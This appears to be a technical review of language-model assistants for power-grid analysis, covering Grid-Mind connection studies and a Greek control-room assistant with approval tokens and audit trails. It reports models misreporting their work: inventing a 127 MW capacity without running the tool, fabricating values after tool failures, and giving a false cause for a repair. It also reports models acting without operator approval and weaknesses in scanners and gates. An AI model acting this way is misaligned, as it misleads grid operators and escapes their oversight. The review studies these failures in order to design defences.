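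Wrong answers that look like right ones are harder for people to catch than for software. Rojas and colleagues added up the line flows that each model reported at each bus and compared the total with the power entering there. On the 118-bus network, the two differed by an average of 83 MW per bus for GPT-5.5. A reader would probably miss this in a long table of plausible numbers, but a few lines of code can detect it without the correct solution.

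This also weakens the premise about evidence. If a model returns every voltage and angle, a gate can check them against the balance equations, just as it would check a solver's output. But the gate can't check an answer such as "line 7 is at 84% of its limit" without solving the problem again. So the premise is true of the short answers that people usually want, but an engineer could design a system in which the model calculates and returns the whole solution, which must then pass the gate.

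If the gate in such a system applies one residual tolerance everywhere, it will be least reliable near the limits of the network, where a small residual can correspond to a large voltage error. Suppose the load in the single-line example rises to 2.499 units, where the normal voltage is 0.51. A reported voltage of 0.50 misses the reactive balance by only 0.001 units, but the voltage is wrong by 0.01. At the original load, the same imbalance would mean a voltage error of about 0.0001. A conventional solver that stops too early has the same weakness, but it can keep iterating until the residual is negligible.

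There is little evidence from repeated runs. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so their answers to the same question can vary, but Chen and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues ran each model once per question. In the household scheduling tests by Zhao and colleagues, two models gave the same schedule on all three runs. Gemini's results show that changes in wording can affect the answers, and users will word the same request differently.

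If a future model never made arithmetic mistakes, the premise about numerical errors would no longer hold, and neither would the one about variation, at least for the same inputs and equations. But the model could still mistake line 12 for line 21 or use the wrong equation, and the result would look just as convincing. An operator or accident investigator would also still want evidence that a particular number was right, beyond the model's good record. These are reasons to keep the gate and record the inputs, but not to ban the model from calculating permanently. For now, the ban rests on the model's error rate and on the speed and known behaviour of existing solvers.

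### Solvers that the model writes itself

A stronger reply is that a capable model can write and run its own solver. Chen and Yin (2026) tested this in *Training Numerical Intelligence via Auto-Diagnosis and Skill Discovery* by forbidding three models to use existing solvers. Each model wrote a power-flow program and could run and debug it on 5,000 cases of a 118-bus network. Chen and Yin then ran each finished program on 10,000 hidden cases.

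GPT-5.5 wrote a Newton-Raphson solver with a safeguard on the length of each step. The solver's mean residual was 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it took about 0.7 seconds per case. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 wrote solvers with residuals of similar size. When GPT-5.5 calculated line flows unaided on a network of this size, they were off by 99 MW. Evidently, it can implement the method but fails when it has to carry out thousands of operations in text.

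Optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generation that stays within every voltage and line limit, was harder. On 5,000 heavily loaded cases of a 57-bus network, the first solvers from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 passed 97.8%, 78.8% and 14.4% of cases. Qwen's program used a sound general method but scaled the problem badly. The numbers describing cost were about 3,700 times larger than those in a typical constraint, so the program took steps too short to make much progress, detected a stall and stopped.

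The remedy was a scaling procedure, published by Wächter and Biegler in 2006, that underlies the established solver Ipopt. Qwen's pass rate rose to 98.4% after it found the procedure through a guided search of the literature. An engineer who called Ipopt would have had that fix from the start. Revision without such guidance was unreliable. When Chen and Yin asked the models to improve their solvers for power flow and for another kind of equation, the error rose in five of nine comparisons.

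These results change what counts as a trusted tool more than they undermine the rule. A solver that a model wrote and engineers then froze and tested on 10,000 hidden cases has a better record than many programs written by people. Engineers can trust it because of this testing, which code written afresh for each request lacks.

Newly written code can also produce the right number by an incorrect method. In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) gave 14 models 2,000 tasks that required a short program for pandapower. Because the library does the solving, most failures came from how the models used it, such as calling functions that don't exist or misreading a results table. They supplied the relevant documentation before the model wrote its program and used error messages to guide up to three rounds of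 repair. This raised accuracy by 32 to 56 percentage points over an unassisted first attempt for every model above the smallest size.

They then reviewed programs that had returned the correct number, to see whether each had done the analysis the user asked for. With the full method, 88% had, compared with 66% with plain repair, in which the model got error messages but not the tailored documentation. For instance, a program might fail to disconnect a line and report that nothing is overloaded. That answer would be correct by luck if the real outage caused no overload, but the same program would miss an overload when the outage did cause one.

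### Wind power, where no solver exists

A solver can't calculate some quantities from equations, such as a wind turbine's output over the next two days, which depends on future weather. Rojas and colleagues had models forecast this output directly, using data recorded every ten minutes from 134 turbines. Each model received 14 days of wind speed, wind direction, temperature and power output, and had to return 288 values for the next 48 hours.

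They tried three kinds of prompt. The simplest contained only a request for the forecast. The second added some physics, such as the fact that power rises with the cube of wind speed until it levels off near 1,500 kW, and specified a fixed output format. The most detailed also condensed the history into 16 levels and included wind speeds for the next 48 hours. They compared the results with those of a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network for sequential data.

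The GRU's two reported errors at 48 hours cannot both be correct. Its mean absolute error is given as 351.34 kW and its root-mean-square error as 280.28 kW. Root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large errors, so it can never be smaller than the mean absolute error on the same forecasts. Errors of 100 and 300 kW, for instance, have a mean of 200 kW and a root mean square of about 224 kW. Gemini 3 Flash with the elaborate prompt appeared to beat the GRU with a mean absolute error of 189.79 kW, but that comparison relies on one of the two inconsistent figures.

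Which model did better depends on which figure is wrong. If the two figures were swapped, Gemini was better on both measures. If only the mean absolute error is wrong, the GRU had a lower root-mean-square error than Gemini's 292.34.

The comparison is unreliable for two other reasons. The wind speeds for the coming 48 hours came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather computed afterwards from observations, so a real forecaster could not have had them. Gemini's scores also match, after rounding, those in a published example for one turbine on one day, so the figure in the results may not be an average over many turbines.

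The checks on these forecasts could confirm only that each contained 288 values between 0 and 1,500 kW. A forecast of 700 kW for every step would pass, and so would a very inaccurate one. At three hours ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a mean error of 1,102 kW with the elaborate prompt and 335 kW with the plainest one, on a turbine that produces at most about 1,500 kW.

Rojas and colleagues accept that such a forecast can't be solver-grounded and want systems to present it with its uncertainty and past accuracy. This seems right for both the GRU and the language model. An operator can't verify either model's forecasts in advance, so the operator has to choose between the models by their past accuracy, which these results don't measure reliably.

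### Correct numbers and unrepaired grids

When a solver exists, its results can show exactly what is wrong with a grid without showing how to fix it. GridDebugAgent, another system by Rojas and colleagues, tries to repair networks with overloaded lines, voltages outside their limits or no power-flow solution. GPT-4o reads the solver's results, proposes a change such as a new generator setting, and runs the solver again. It repeats this until the violations are gone or it reaches 50 iterations.

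The test had 13 scenarios on each of three networks. Three of the 39 scenarios were the unmodified networks, which can themselves violate strict limits. GridDebugAgent removed every violation in 17 scenarios, of which eight were on the 14-bus network, six on the 30-bus network and three on the 57-bus network. Across all scenarios, it reduced the total number of violations from 497 to 237. In four of the 57-bus scenarios, the power flow still had not converged at the end. Larger networks also needed more tool calls, with an average of 42.5 on 57 buses compared with 13 on 14 buses, and some runs reached their iteration limit.

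The model-only baseline repaired three scenarios and left 475 violations. It had to choose a single action without running a simulation, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the solver from the benefit of being able to try again. The repair count also does not measure the side effects of a repair. The available actions included cutting off load, so a network that met its limits because customers had lost power would count as fully repaired.

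Chowdhury and colleagues compared this kind of search with simpler ones. They asked GPT-5.4 where to connect small generators on a local network to reduce losses and keep voltages steady. GPT-5.4 found the best placement in 20% of cases alone, and in 70% when a solver scored up to ten proposals over five rounds. A simple rule of thumb with the same solver found it in 55% of cases and took 0.024 seconds, compared with 445 seconds for GPT-5.4. The hardest cases had 2,278 possible placements. At roughly the speed of the simple methods, the solver could have tried them all in several seconds and been certain of the answer. It would be better here for the model to recognise the problem and hand over the whole search, as EVAgent does with its schedules.

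Even a successful repair can come with a false explanation. In GridDebugAgent's example, the user disconnects a line, and the solver finds voltages of 1.070 and 1.090 at buses 5 and 7. The agent lowers two generator settings, confirms that no violations remain, and reports that the outage caused the high voltages. But PFAgent's run on the intact 14-bus network shows the same voltages at those buses. If both examples use that network, as they appear to, the voltages were already too high before the line went out. Every number in the report matches the solver's output, but an engineer who believed the explanation would look for the cause in the wrong place.

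## Grid connection studies and answers given without the tool

GridDebugAgent's explanation was false, but it was based on numbers from a solver. A language model can also skip the solver and make up the number. One example comes from connection studies, which engineers carry out before a new power station or large consumer connects to the grid.

### What a connection study decides

A developer who wants to connect a solar farm or a data centre to the grid applies to the grid company. The company's engineers work out how the project would change voltages and line loads, whether the grid could still keep working if any single component failed, and what new equipment the project would need. Hydro One, a utility in Ontario, does not grant capacity until it has completed this assessment, which also gives the applicant a cost estimate that may be off by 50% either way.

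Grid connection studies are slow. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) cites an increase in the average study time from 2.1 to 5.0 years, and more than 2,600 GW of generation and storage waiting in US queues in 2023. Data centres are adding to the pressure. The National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) describes proceedings on large loads that the US energy regulator opened in June 2026.

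Grid-Mind, which Shamseldein presented in February 2026, is a research prototype that runs connection studies from plain-language requests. Its language model can call eleven tools and explains the results, but solvers and fixed rules determine whether a project passes. The prototype uses open-source solvers, and its link to PSS/E, a commercial simulator for utilities, is a placeholder. *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026) has since connected agents to PSS/E.

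### Four stages and their pass marks

| Stage | Calculation | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Steady state | Power flow with the project connected | The solver converges, voltages stay between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit, and no line exceeds its normal rating |
| Loss of single elements | Power flow with each element removed in turn | The project causes no new failures under emergency limits (0.90 to 1.10 per unit, 110% thermal loading) |
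| Transient simulation | Usually 10 seconds, with a fault of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the connection point | The run finishes, and the generators' final angles lie within one full turn of each other |
| Short-circuit screen | Strength of the grid at the bus divided by the size of the project | The ratio is at least 3 |

The last two stages are optional and apply only to solar farms, batteries and other sources that connect through power electronics. The second stage compares the grid with and without the project, so an existing failure, such as one that occurs when line 12 trips, does not block every new project. However, a project can make an existing failure much worse and still pass unless the user turns on a separate test for this.

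Grid-Mind's short-circuit screen can overstate the strength of the grid, and a user would not see this in the result. The screen estimates strength from the lines that meet at the bus, as if the neighbouring buses held their voltages constant. Suppose a bus connects through a reactance of 0.1 per unit to a neighbour, which connects through another 0.1 to a strong source. On a base of 100 MVA, the estimate is 100 / 0.1 = 1,000 MVA, but the true strength is 100 / 0.2 = 500 MVA. A 250 MVA solar farm would pass with a ratio of 4 when the real ratio is 2. Shamseldein calls the estimate a proxy that a utility's own short-circuit study should replace before any real approval. He also says the transient test does not replace a utility's criteria, which may cover how quickly voltage recovers or how far frequency falls.

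### Searching for the largest connection

Developers often want to know how large a project a bus could accept. Grid-Mind finds this limit by bisection. It runs a full study at the midpoint of a range, keeps the upper half if the project passes and the lower half if it fails, and repeats until the range is no wider than 1 MW. If the range starts at 0 to 500 MW, it is 1.95 MW wide after eight steps and 0.98 MW wide after nine, so the search takes nine steps.

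Suppose the true limit is 4.2 MW. The tool rejects 250, 125, 62.5, 31.3, 15.6 and 7.8 MW, approves 3.9, then rejects 5.9 and 4.9. It reports 3.9 MW, the largest size it approved, along with the stage and component that caused the rejection at 4.9 MW. On a test network with 186 branches, this one answer would take up to 1,674 power flows if the tool removed each branch in turn at all nine steps.

Bisection assumes that if a project of one size fails, every larger one fails too, which is usually but not always reasonable. For example, a line into a town might already be overloaded by 10 MW. A solar farm of at least 10 MW in the town would relieve the overload, but if the farm's own connection can carry only 15 MW, only sizes from 10 to 15 MW would pass. The search would try 15.6 MW, which is too large, then 7.8 MW, which is too small, and continue down to 1 MW without approving anything.

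Grid-Mind checks for contradictions, such as an approval at a higher power than an earlier rejection. If it finds one, it scans the range at coarse intervals and reports the largest size that passed, without claiming an exact limit. But bisection alone can never produce such a contradiction, because each new size lies above every size approved so far and below every size rejected. The check can help only if the tool also tests other sizes, such as the ends of the range. In the town's case, testing the ends would not reveal a contradiction either, since 0 and 500 MW both fail. The mistake would at least be cautious, because it would deny capacity that exists.

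### The 127 MW answer

During development, someone asked the system for the maximum load at bus 14 of the 118-bus test network. The language model was DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason at length before it answers. It replied that the limit was about 127 MW, without calling the capacity search. The verified limit was 3.9 MW, so the answer was about 33 times too high. (If the search covered 0 to 500 MW, the true limit lies between 3.9 and 4.9 MW.)

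The solvers were working, but the system had no solver output to compare with the answer. A faithfulness check that looks only for mismatches will find none in that case, so a gate has to treat a missing tool result as a failure.

Shamseldein associates the failure with models trained to reason. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect support in *The Reasoning Trap*, where they asked models questions that needed a tool but supplied none. The small model Qwen2.5-7B invented a tool or its output in 34.8% of cases, and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did so in 74.3%. Even reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems raised the rate. The support is indirect because these models had no suitable tool, whereas DeepSeek-R1 had the right tool in Grid-Mind and didn't use it.

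The software around the model can also cause the problem. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found that 13 models reported tool results without running any tool in 0 to 42.5% of recorded runs, depending on the model. Often the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same response, and the software accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the call. An engineer can fix that by making the software stop the model as soon as it has written a call.

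### Three defences and what gets past them

Grid-Mind's first defence is an instruction telling the model never to state a specific value for a grid element unless the value came from a tool in the current conversation or is a well-known published standard. The model can ignore this, and other experiments suggest that instructions alone are weak. In *AgentAM*, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026) built an assistant for metal 3D printing, in which Claude Opus 4.5 calls fitted models to predict the effect of laser power and speed. They then removed the tools and told the model to say so when no tool was available. In 70% of its answers to requests for predictions, the model said it had no tool but gave estimates anyway. In another 16%, it gave a substantive answer without saying that it had no tool.

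The second defence is forced routing. Before a message reaches the language model, ordinary code checks whether the user is asking for the capacity of a particular bus or for the bus with the most capacity. If so, the code runs the capacity search and returns the result. Shamseldein describes this defence as impossible to bypass because the model cannot invent a number. That holds only for questions the code recognises. "How much more can the Riverside substation take?" doesn't mention a bus and might go to the model instead. A question about the voltage at bus 30 would also go to the model, because forced routing covers only capacity.

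The third defence scans the finished answer for unsupported numbers. It looks for patterns such as a number followed by "MW" or "pu", and ignores those near safe phrases such as a reference to a published standard. If it finds any other match and no analysis tool has run in that turn, it adds a warning and suggests a simulation. It is not a verification gate, because it doesn't block the answer, and the user would still see "127 MW" with the warning underneath.

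The scanner also misses numbers phrased in unexpected ways, such as "a little over a hundred megawatts". More seriously, it does not trace each number to its source. If the model runs a power flow and then invents a capacity in the same turn, the power flow exempts the whole answer from the warning.

A failed tool call can create the same gap. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool responses that contained no usable value. When the response carried an error status, the model always reported the failure under their standard prompt. When the status was "ok" but the value had been blacked out, 45.3% of answers presented an unusable or invented value as real, or gave a false reason for not answering. A scanner that exempts every turn with a tool call would not flag any of these answers. Making the model write, before answering,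 whether retrieval had succeeded reduced the overall rate from 14.10% to 0.87%.

Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani measured how much a stricter scanner can catch. Their scanner blocks answers that lack support from a tool call, and it does not count a call that returned an error. With the assistant's usual prompt but no tools, it blocked 82% of answers, mostly because the model had written imitation tool calls as text. With a neutral prompt, the imitation calls disappeared and the scanner blocked only 12% of answers, although the model still gave unsupported predictions for 90% of the requests for predictions. With more rules, the scanner caught 62% of these unsupported predictions. A further rule against verdicts without numbers would have blocked 17 of 29 legitimate answers.

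Scanning is therefore useful as a backup check, but it misses too much to be the main protection. A stronger remedy, used in a Greek grid assistant, is to have the model write an identifier and let software insert the number.

### What the tests of Grid-Mind measured

Shamseldein tested the complete system with DeepSeek-V3 on 50 requests about the 118-bus network. The system chose the right tool, or correctly chose none, in 42 of them (84.0%). It extracted every scored detail correctly, but the scoring excluded turns in which it only asked a question.

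The weakest results include those for some of the simplest requests. When the user supplied everything needed, the system acted correctly in 11 of 16 cases, and most of its errors were unnecessary requests for confirmation. GPT-4o did worse in a small trial, where it kept asking questions and started none of the eight studies. These tests don't measure whether the engineering results are right, and Shamseldein has not yet compared those results with reference studies from utility software.

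After each failure in a second set of 56 conversations, a language model wrote a short lesson, which the software added to later prompts. With no further changes to the lessons, the system passed 55 of the 56. But the lessons came from failures on this same set, so the score is weak evidence of how the system would perform in new conversations.

The test of the defences is even less informative. Shamseldein switched off forced routing and the scanner and asked DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 eight capacity questions each. Both models called the capacity search every time, and neither invented a number that the scanner could detect. The results were the same with the defences on. The 127 MW failure did not recur, so the experiment can't show that either defence prevents it. Eight successes in a row are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%.

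The only clear difference was speed. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 94 seconds without the two defences and 28 with them, probably because forced routing skips the model's long reasoning. This speed gain is a practical reason to route predictable questions in code, even if newer models rarely skip a tool. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, called the prediction tool in 324 of 325 simple requests when Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani left it available.

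### Asking for missing inputs

A study needs the bus, the power in megawatts and the type of project. An earlier version of Grid-Mind assumed that a project was a load if the user didn't specify the type. If the project was a solar farm, the study then had the power flowing in the wrong direction and skipped the two stages meant for power electronics. The result was correct for a load but not for the project the user asked about, a similar error to the mix-up of lines 12 and 21.

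Grid-Mind now has code that checks for missing inputs before the model can act, and asks the user for them. It still treats a "data center" as a load, because the term is unambiguous. Of 15 requests with a missing bus, power or type, the number handled correctly rose from 2 to 15. Human engineers work in a similar way. The Ontario Energy Board's *Connection Impact Assessment (CIA) Application* has mandatory fields, and the utility may return an incomplete form.

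Letting the model decide whether a request contains enough information is riskier than checking with code. Chowdhury and colleagues tested ten models without tools. The models handled 78% of questions correctly when the question included enough information, and 41% when needed information was missing. Code can reliably find an empty field, but it can't reliably find a mistyped bus number.

### Old results presented as new evidence

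Grid-Mind stores completed studies so that the model can answer follow-up questions without running them again. Shamseldein noticed that the model sometimes supported a result by citing "historical studies" when it was referring to a simulation from earlier in the same conversation. The number was real, but citing it again added no evidence, because any mistake in the simulation, such as using the wrong network, would also be in the "historical" result.

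His remedy is to note in the prompt that stored results come from earlier simulations in the current session and are not independent data. The model can ignore this note like any other instruction. The note may also be wrong, because the memory keeps results from previous sessions too. A stored capacity may no longer apply if another project has since connected nearby. The scanner doesn't help much, since it can give the same warning for a genuine 3.9 MW from memory and an invented 127 MW.

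In *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026) pass a system on a task only if its number is right and a replay of its recorded tool calls shows that it ran the required study on the required state of the grid. Their company's system passed 516 of 519 tasks. A rival system with ready-made grid tools called them in only 46 tasks and mostly wrote its own code for the solver pandapower, yet scored 99.4%. Bypassing the supplied tools did little harm because the code still called a solver and left a record to inspect. The researchers knew in advance which study each task required, but in a real application the engineer has to judge from the record whether the model ran the right one.

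## Enforced rules and operator approval in a Greek grid assistant

Grid-Mind's language model can put any number in an answer, and a scanner then looks for unsupported ones. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) describe an assistant whose model is not allowed to write numbers at all. The assistant is a prototype for the control room of the Greek transmission grid, and they have tested it on a benchmark but not yet with operators.

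The assistant works on a digital twin, a computer model that takes in measurements from the physical system it represents. This twin has 35 buses and 46 lines and receives records of load, generation and weather. It calculates power flows with pandapower, the solver that PFAgent also uses. An operator can ask for yesterday's peak load, the voltages at a given hour, or the effect of losing a line.

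Between the model and the twin is a verification gate that Mylonas and colleagues call the governance layer. It enforces four rules:

1. Only tools on a fixed list may run.
2. No request may exceed its step budget, which is five steps by default.
3. No action with side effects may run without the operator's approval.
4. Every number the operator sees must come from the twin or from the checked inputs of the request.

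### From the question to the audit record

Suppose an operator asks, "Could the grid have survived the loss of line 12 at 6 pm yesterday?" The model can respond only with a tool call or a final answer. Here it proposes a call to the line-outage simulation, with line 12 and the hour as arguments. The layer reads this response as data and never runs it as code.

The layer first checks that the tool is on its list of nine. Two of these find and retrieve measurements, two read notifications, one describes the network, two run simulations and two start forecasts. The layer then checks the arguments against the types and ranges that the tool accepts. This check would reject an impossible date but not line 21 entered by mistake for line 12. If the model has already made the same call during this request, the layer doesn't run it again.

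The line-outage simulation counts as an action with side effects, so the layer stops and requests approval. Once the operator approves, the twin reconstructs the state of the grid at 6 pm, removes line 12 and solves the power flow.

The layer condenses the result into a summary that contains the number of violations, the worst-affected parts of the network and any gaps in the assessment. If the solver finds no solution, the summary marks the assessment as unavailable. Without that precaution, a failed calculation could produce an empty list of violations, which would make the network appear to have none. The twin also marks missing measurements as missing instead of treating them as zero.

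If the model comments on the result, it receives only the summary, not the full tables of voltages and flows. The layer checks the comment, fills in the numbers and shows the answer to the operator. It also permanently records every tool call, blocked request, approval and answer in an audit trail, with the arguments, the outcome and the tool's raw output. An engineer can use the trail to find which calculation produced a voltage and which user approved it.

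The step budget prevents the model from calling tools indefinitely. It counts attempted calls as well as completed ones, and when it runs out, the model must give a final answer, which goes through the usual checks. Of 78 test runs without the limit, 33 went over five steps and one made 14 calls. A limit of three was too tight: the model completed 19 of 24 two-step tasks, compared with 21 when the limit was five or eight. Other work, such as GridDebugAgent's repairs, needs a much larger budget.

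### Numbers by identifier

Each value in a summary has an identifier, such as F1 or F2, which links it to its variable, unit, time and the tool that produced it. The inputs of the request have identifiers too, beginning with P1. Suppose the simulation finds one overloaded line. F1 might then be the number of overloads, 1, and F2 the highest loading, 104% on line 7 at 6 pm. In simplified form, the model could write:

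"The loss of line P1 causes F1 overload, with a highest loading of F2."

The layer turns this into "The loss of line 12 causes 1 overload, with a highest loading of 104%." Below the answer, it adds a results block listing each cited value with its variable, unit, time and source. A further line gives the tool's name and the arguments it received.

If the model writes "104%" itself, the layer withholds the whole answer, even though the number is right. It does the same if the model cites an identifier that doesn't exist. The operator then sees a standard presentation of the last summary, without the model's commentary. The layer can be strict because the operator still gets the numbers when an answer is rejected.

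Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, where models wrote the names of data fields and a program replaced the names with their values. In 20 summaries of basketball games, more than 99.5% of these references pointed to the right field. In a separate study, readers took 20% less time on average to check a text that had the references.

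*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a looser arrangement. The model writes both a number and an identifier, and the display software compares the number with the stored value under a stated policy, such as an exact match or rounding. Numbers that pass get a "verified" mark, and the rest appear without one. The policy must be chosen carefully. Rounding to whole numbers would let the model write a growth rate of 5.7% as 6%, but it would also let the model write a voltage of 1.1 per unit, which is above the usual limit, as 1 per unit. The Greek assistant doesn't need this comparison, because the layer supplies the value itself.

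Solatorio warns that readers may take the mark as a guarantee of the whole answer, when it shows only that a number matches its source. The warning also applies to the Greek assistant, because the model still writes the commentary around the numbers. The model could write that a loading of F2 is "comfortably within the limit", and the layer would replace F2 with 104%. The model could also give a false cause for the overload, as GridDebugAgent did for its high voltages.

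Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. The block of results lists only the values that the model cited, so if the model reports the voltages and leaves out the overload, the overload is missing from the block too, and the answer still complies with all four rules. The layer already produces a complete summary whenever it withholds the model's text, and showing that summary below every answer would fix this.

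### A token for each approval

Three of the nine tools need approval: the line-outage simulation and the two that start forecasts. When the model proposes one of them, the layer creates a single-use token and the dashboard prompts the operator, who has to confirm with a separate action on the screen. Typing "yes, go ahead" in the conversation does not approve the call, and neither does a message claiming that a supervisor has agreed.

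The layer ties each token to the user, the session, the tool and the exact arguments. Approval to simulate the loss of line 12 therefore can't authorise simulating the loss of line 21, and another user can't use the token. Each token expires after five minutes unless the system's managers set a different lifetime. If two processes present the same token at once, only one succeeds.

The audit trail records the use of a token and the completion of the approved action as separate events. This matters because an approved action may never run. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested several popular frameworks for building AI agents and found that one, CrewAI, could lose approved actions when it resumed after a pause. It stored the approval but failed to put the action back in its queue, and 336 of 672 approved actions never ran. An operator who had approved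 a switching command could believe a line was out of service when it was still live. The Greek assistant's audit trail would show such a failure as a used token without a completed action.

### What the tests found

The benchmark has 118 tasks. Of these, 62 are ordinary requests for measurements, notifications, network data, power flows or a two-step combination of tools. Another 12 need approval, 12 contain invalid inputs, 10 ask for missing data, 8 involve a failed service and 14 are hostile.

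In the main campaign, Mylonas and colleagues ran every task five times with Mistral-Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, for a total of 590 runs. They then ran every task three times with each of four models, including Mistral-Nemo, for another 1,416 runs. All four models can run on a single graphics card, so a grid company could keep the whole system on its own premises. A scoring program used the audit trail to check whether the rules were followed, instead of relying on the model's account of its actions.

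All four rules held in every run where they applied. Task success was lower, at 93.7% in the main campaign, or 94.4% after two of the researchers judged five answers that the scoring program could not. In the comparison of models, success ranged from 89.8% to 94.1%. Mistral-Nemo, the smallest model, did best, perhaps because the researchers had developed their instructions with it. When they made its output more random, it chose the right tool less often, but the rules still held.

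The main campaign had 70 hostile runs, which included injected instructions and corrupted measurements. In those runs, no unlisted tool ran, nothing that needed approval ran without it, and corrupted values reached the operator only with a warning.

In eleven of the main campaign's failures, the model retrieved the wrong data or used the wrong arguments. For instance, it answered a question about wind power with the solar forecast, or simulated the hour next to the one requested. These failures are the clearest examples of what the rules don't cover, because every number was genuine and traceable but was not the one requested.

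Mylonas and colleagues call such an error "a checkable event rather than a silent one", because the answer names its variable, time and source. An operator who asked about wind would probably notice the word "solar", but a result for 5 pm instead of 6 pm is easier to miss, especially under time pressure. The researchers plan to add a list of easily confused sources so that the layer can ask the operator which one they mean before retrieving anything.

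In three other failures, the model correctly told the user that data was unavailable, but it had not called the retrieval tool to check. It could have given the same answer if the data had been available.

### Zero failures in 1,416 runs

A clean record doesn't prove that the true failure rate is zero. Suppose the layer upholds a rule with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then pⁿ. The usual 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

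pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

If the true violation rate were 0.21%, 1,416 runs would still contain no violations about one time in twenty, because 0.05^(1/1416) is about 0.9979. These results therefore cannot rule out an average of one violation a day in a control room that makes 500 requests a day.

The bound is weaker for the rules that fewer runs tested. Across the four models, only 180 runs tested approval, which gives a lower bound of 98.35%, and 796 ended in an answer, which gives a lower bound of 99.62% for the rule about numbers.

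Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the equivalent formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They assume independent patients, but the runs here are not independent because the researchers repeated the same 118 tasks, which contain only 87 distinct requests. If each distinct request counted once, the lower bound would be 0.05^(1/87), or 96.6%. Mylonas and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds describe the benchmark, not live operation.

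The formula also treats violations as random. In fixed code, a violation more likely comes from a flaw that certain inputs trigger every time, and thousands of runs will miss it if none of them contains such an input. Knowing whether the tests exercise each check is therefore more useful.

The researchers switched off one check at a time and repeated the relevant tasks. Without the argument check, 18 of 36 invalid requests went through. Without the list of permitted tools, all nine attempts to call an unlisted tool got past the layer, although they then failed because the tools did not exist. The researchers had also planted a harmless unlisted tool, which ran only when the list was off. These tests are good evidence that the checks work on the inputs in the benchmark, but they can't reveal failures on inputs that nobody thought to include.

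### Removing the layer or the model

Two further comparisons separate the layer's contribution from the language model's. In the first, Mistral-Nemo used the same tools without the layer, so it received their raw output and wrote its answers directly. The second kept the layer but replaced the model with a rule-based router, a program that matches words in the request to a tool. Each version ran the full benchmark three times.

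| Measure | Full system | Model without the layer | Router with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that executed an action without the required approval | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Answers with every number supported | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 (39.2%) | 199 of 199 |
| Ordinary requests with the right tool and arguments | 180 of 186 | 177 of 186 | 144 of 186 |
| Ordinary requests completed | 172 of 186 | 88 of 186 | 144 of 186 |

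The 45 out of 45 in the first row was almost certain, because without the layer, nothing in the system could pause an action and wait for approval. The result confirms that the model did not hold back by itself, but a weaker safeguard, such as an instruction to ask first, might have stopped some of the actions.

Without the layer, the model chose the right tool almost as often but then misreported what the tool returned. Of its 98 failures on ordinary requests, 94 contained unsupported quantities. It also invented values in all 30 runs where the requested data was missing. With the layer, a request for a time series gets a standard notice instead of an answer if fewer than half of the expected measurements are present.

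The language model compares less favorably with the router than the table suggests. The router was designed to call only one tool per request, so it failed all 36 runs of the two-step tasks. On ordinary single-step requests, it succeeded in 144 of 150 runs (96%) and mistook "wind" for "solar" in the other six. In the main campaign, the full system succeeded in 235 of 250 runs of the same single-step tasks (94%), or 95.2% after the researchers judged the unclear answers.

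All the two-step tasks also use the same pair of tools in the same order, so one more rule might have let the router handle them. Mylonas and colleagues conclude that the model contributes flexible understanding of language. That is plausible, but they generated the requests from templates, so the tests showed little of it. A fairer test would use questions that operators typed in their own words, including half-finished ones.

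The model also accounts for most of the waiting time. An answer took about 2.1 seconds on average, of which the model used 1.9 seconds and the layer's checks 0.012. An operator needs five to eight steps to get the same result from the dashboard, compared with one request to the assistant. But that count treats typing a whole sentence as one step, so it is a poor measure of how much time an operator would save.

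### Summaries and output checks

The comparison without the layer changed several things at once. To find out which parts protect the numbers, Mylonas and colleagues switched two of them on and off in every combination, using 44 tasks with numerical answers. One part is the summary that the model receives in place of raw data. The other is the output check, which withholds any answer containing a number written by the model. Each combination had 132 runs.

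| Summaries | Output check | Drafts that broke the identifier rule | Delivered answers with every number supported | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2 | 132 | 119 |
| Off | On | 60 | 132 | 113 |
| On | Off | 2 | 131 | 120 |
| Off | Off | 60 | 123 | 106 |

Only the output check guarantees that every number has a source. With the summaries on, it stopped just two of 132 drafts, and one of those contained a correct number, which is why the system completed one more task with the check off.

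The check becomes important when the summaries are off and the model has to work from raw data. The model then broke the identifier rule in 60 drafts, but only nine of them contained an unsupported quantity. A more lenient check could have accepted the other 51, which contained no invented information. The system still completed 113 tasks, because the standard presentation often contained what the operator had asked for.

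With both parts off, 123 of 132 answers still had full support, because the model was using identifiers for many of its numbers. The much worse result without the layer, 39.2%, came from removing the identifiers, the summaries and all the other controls together, and it covered more kinds of task.

### A traceable number from a crude model

The audit trail leads back to the digital twin, which models the Greek grid only roughly. IPTO, which operates the grid, lists 378 substations and 12,000 km of overhead lines. The twin has 35 buses, so it has to leave out or merge most of these.

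The twin also simplifies where electricity is used and generated. It divides the measured national load equally among 20 points on the network, and divides the output of each type of source equally among the generators of that type. In the model, a wind farm at a calm site therefore produces as much as one at a windy site.

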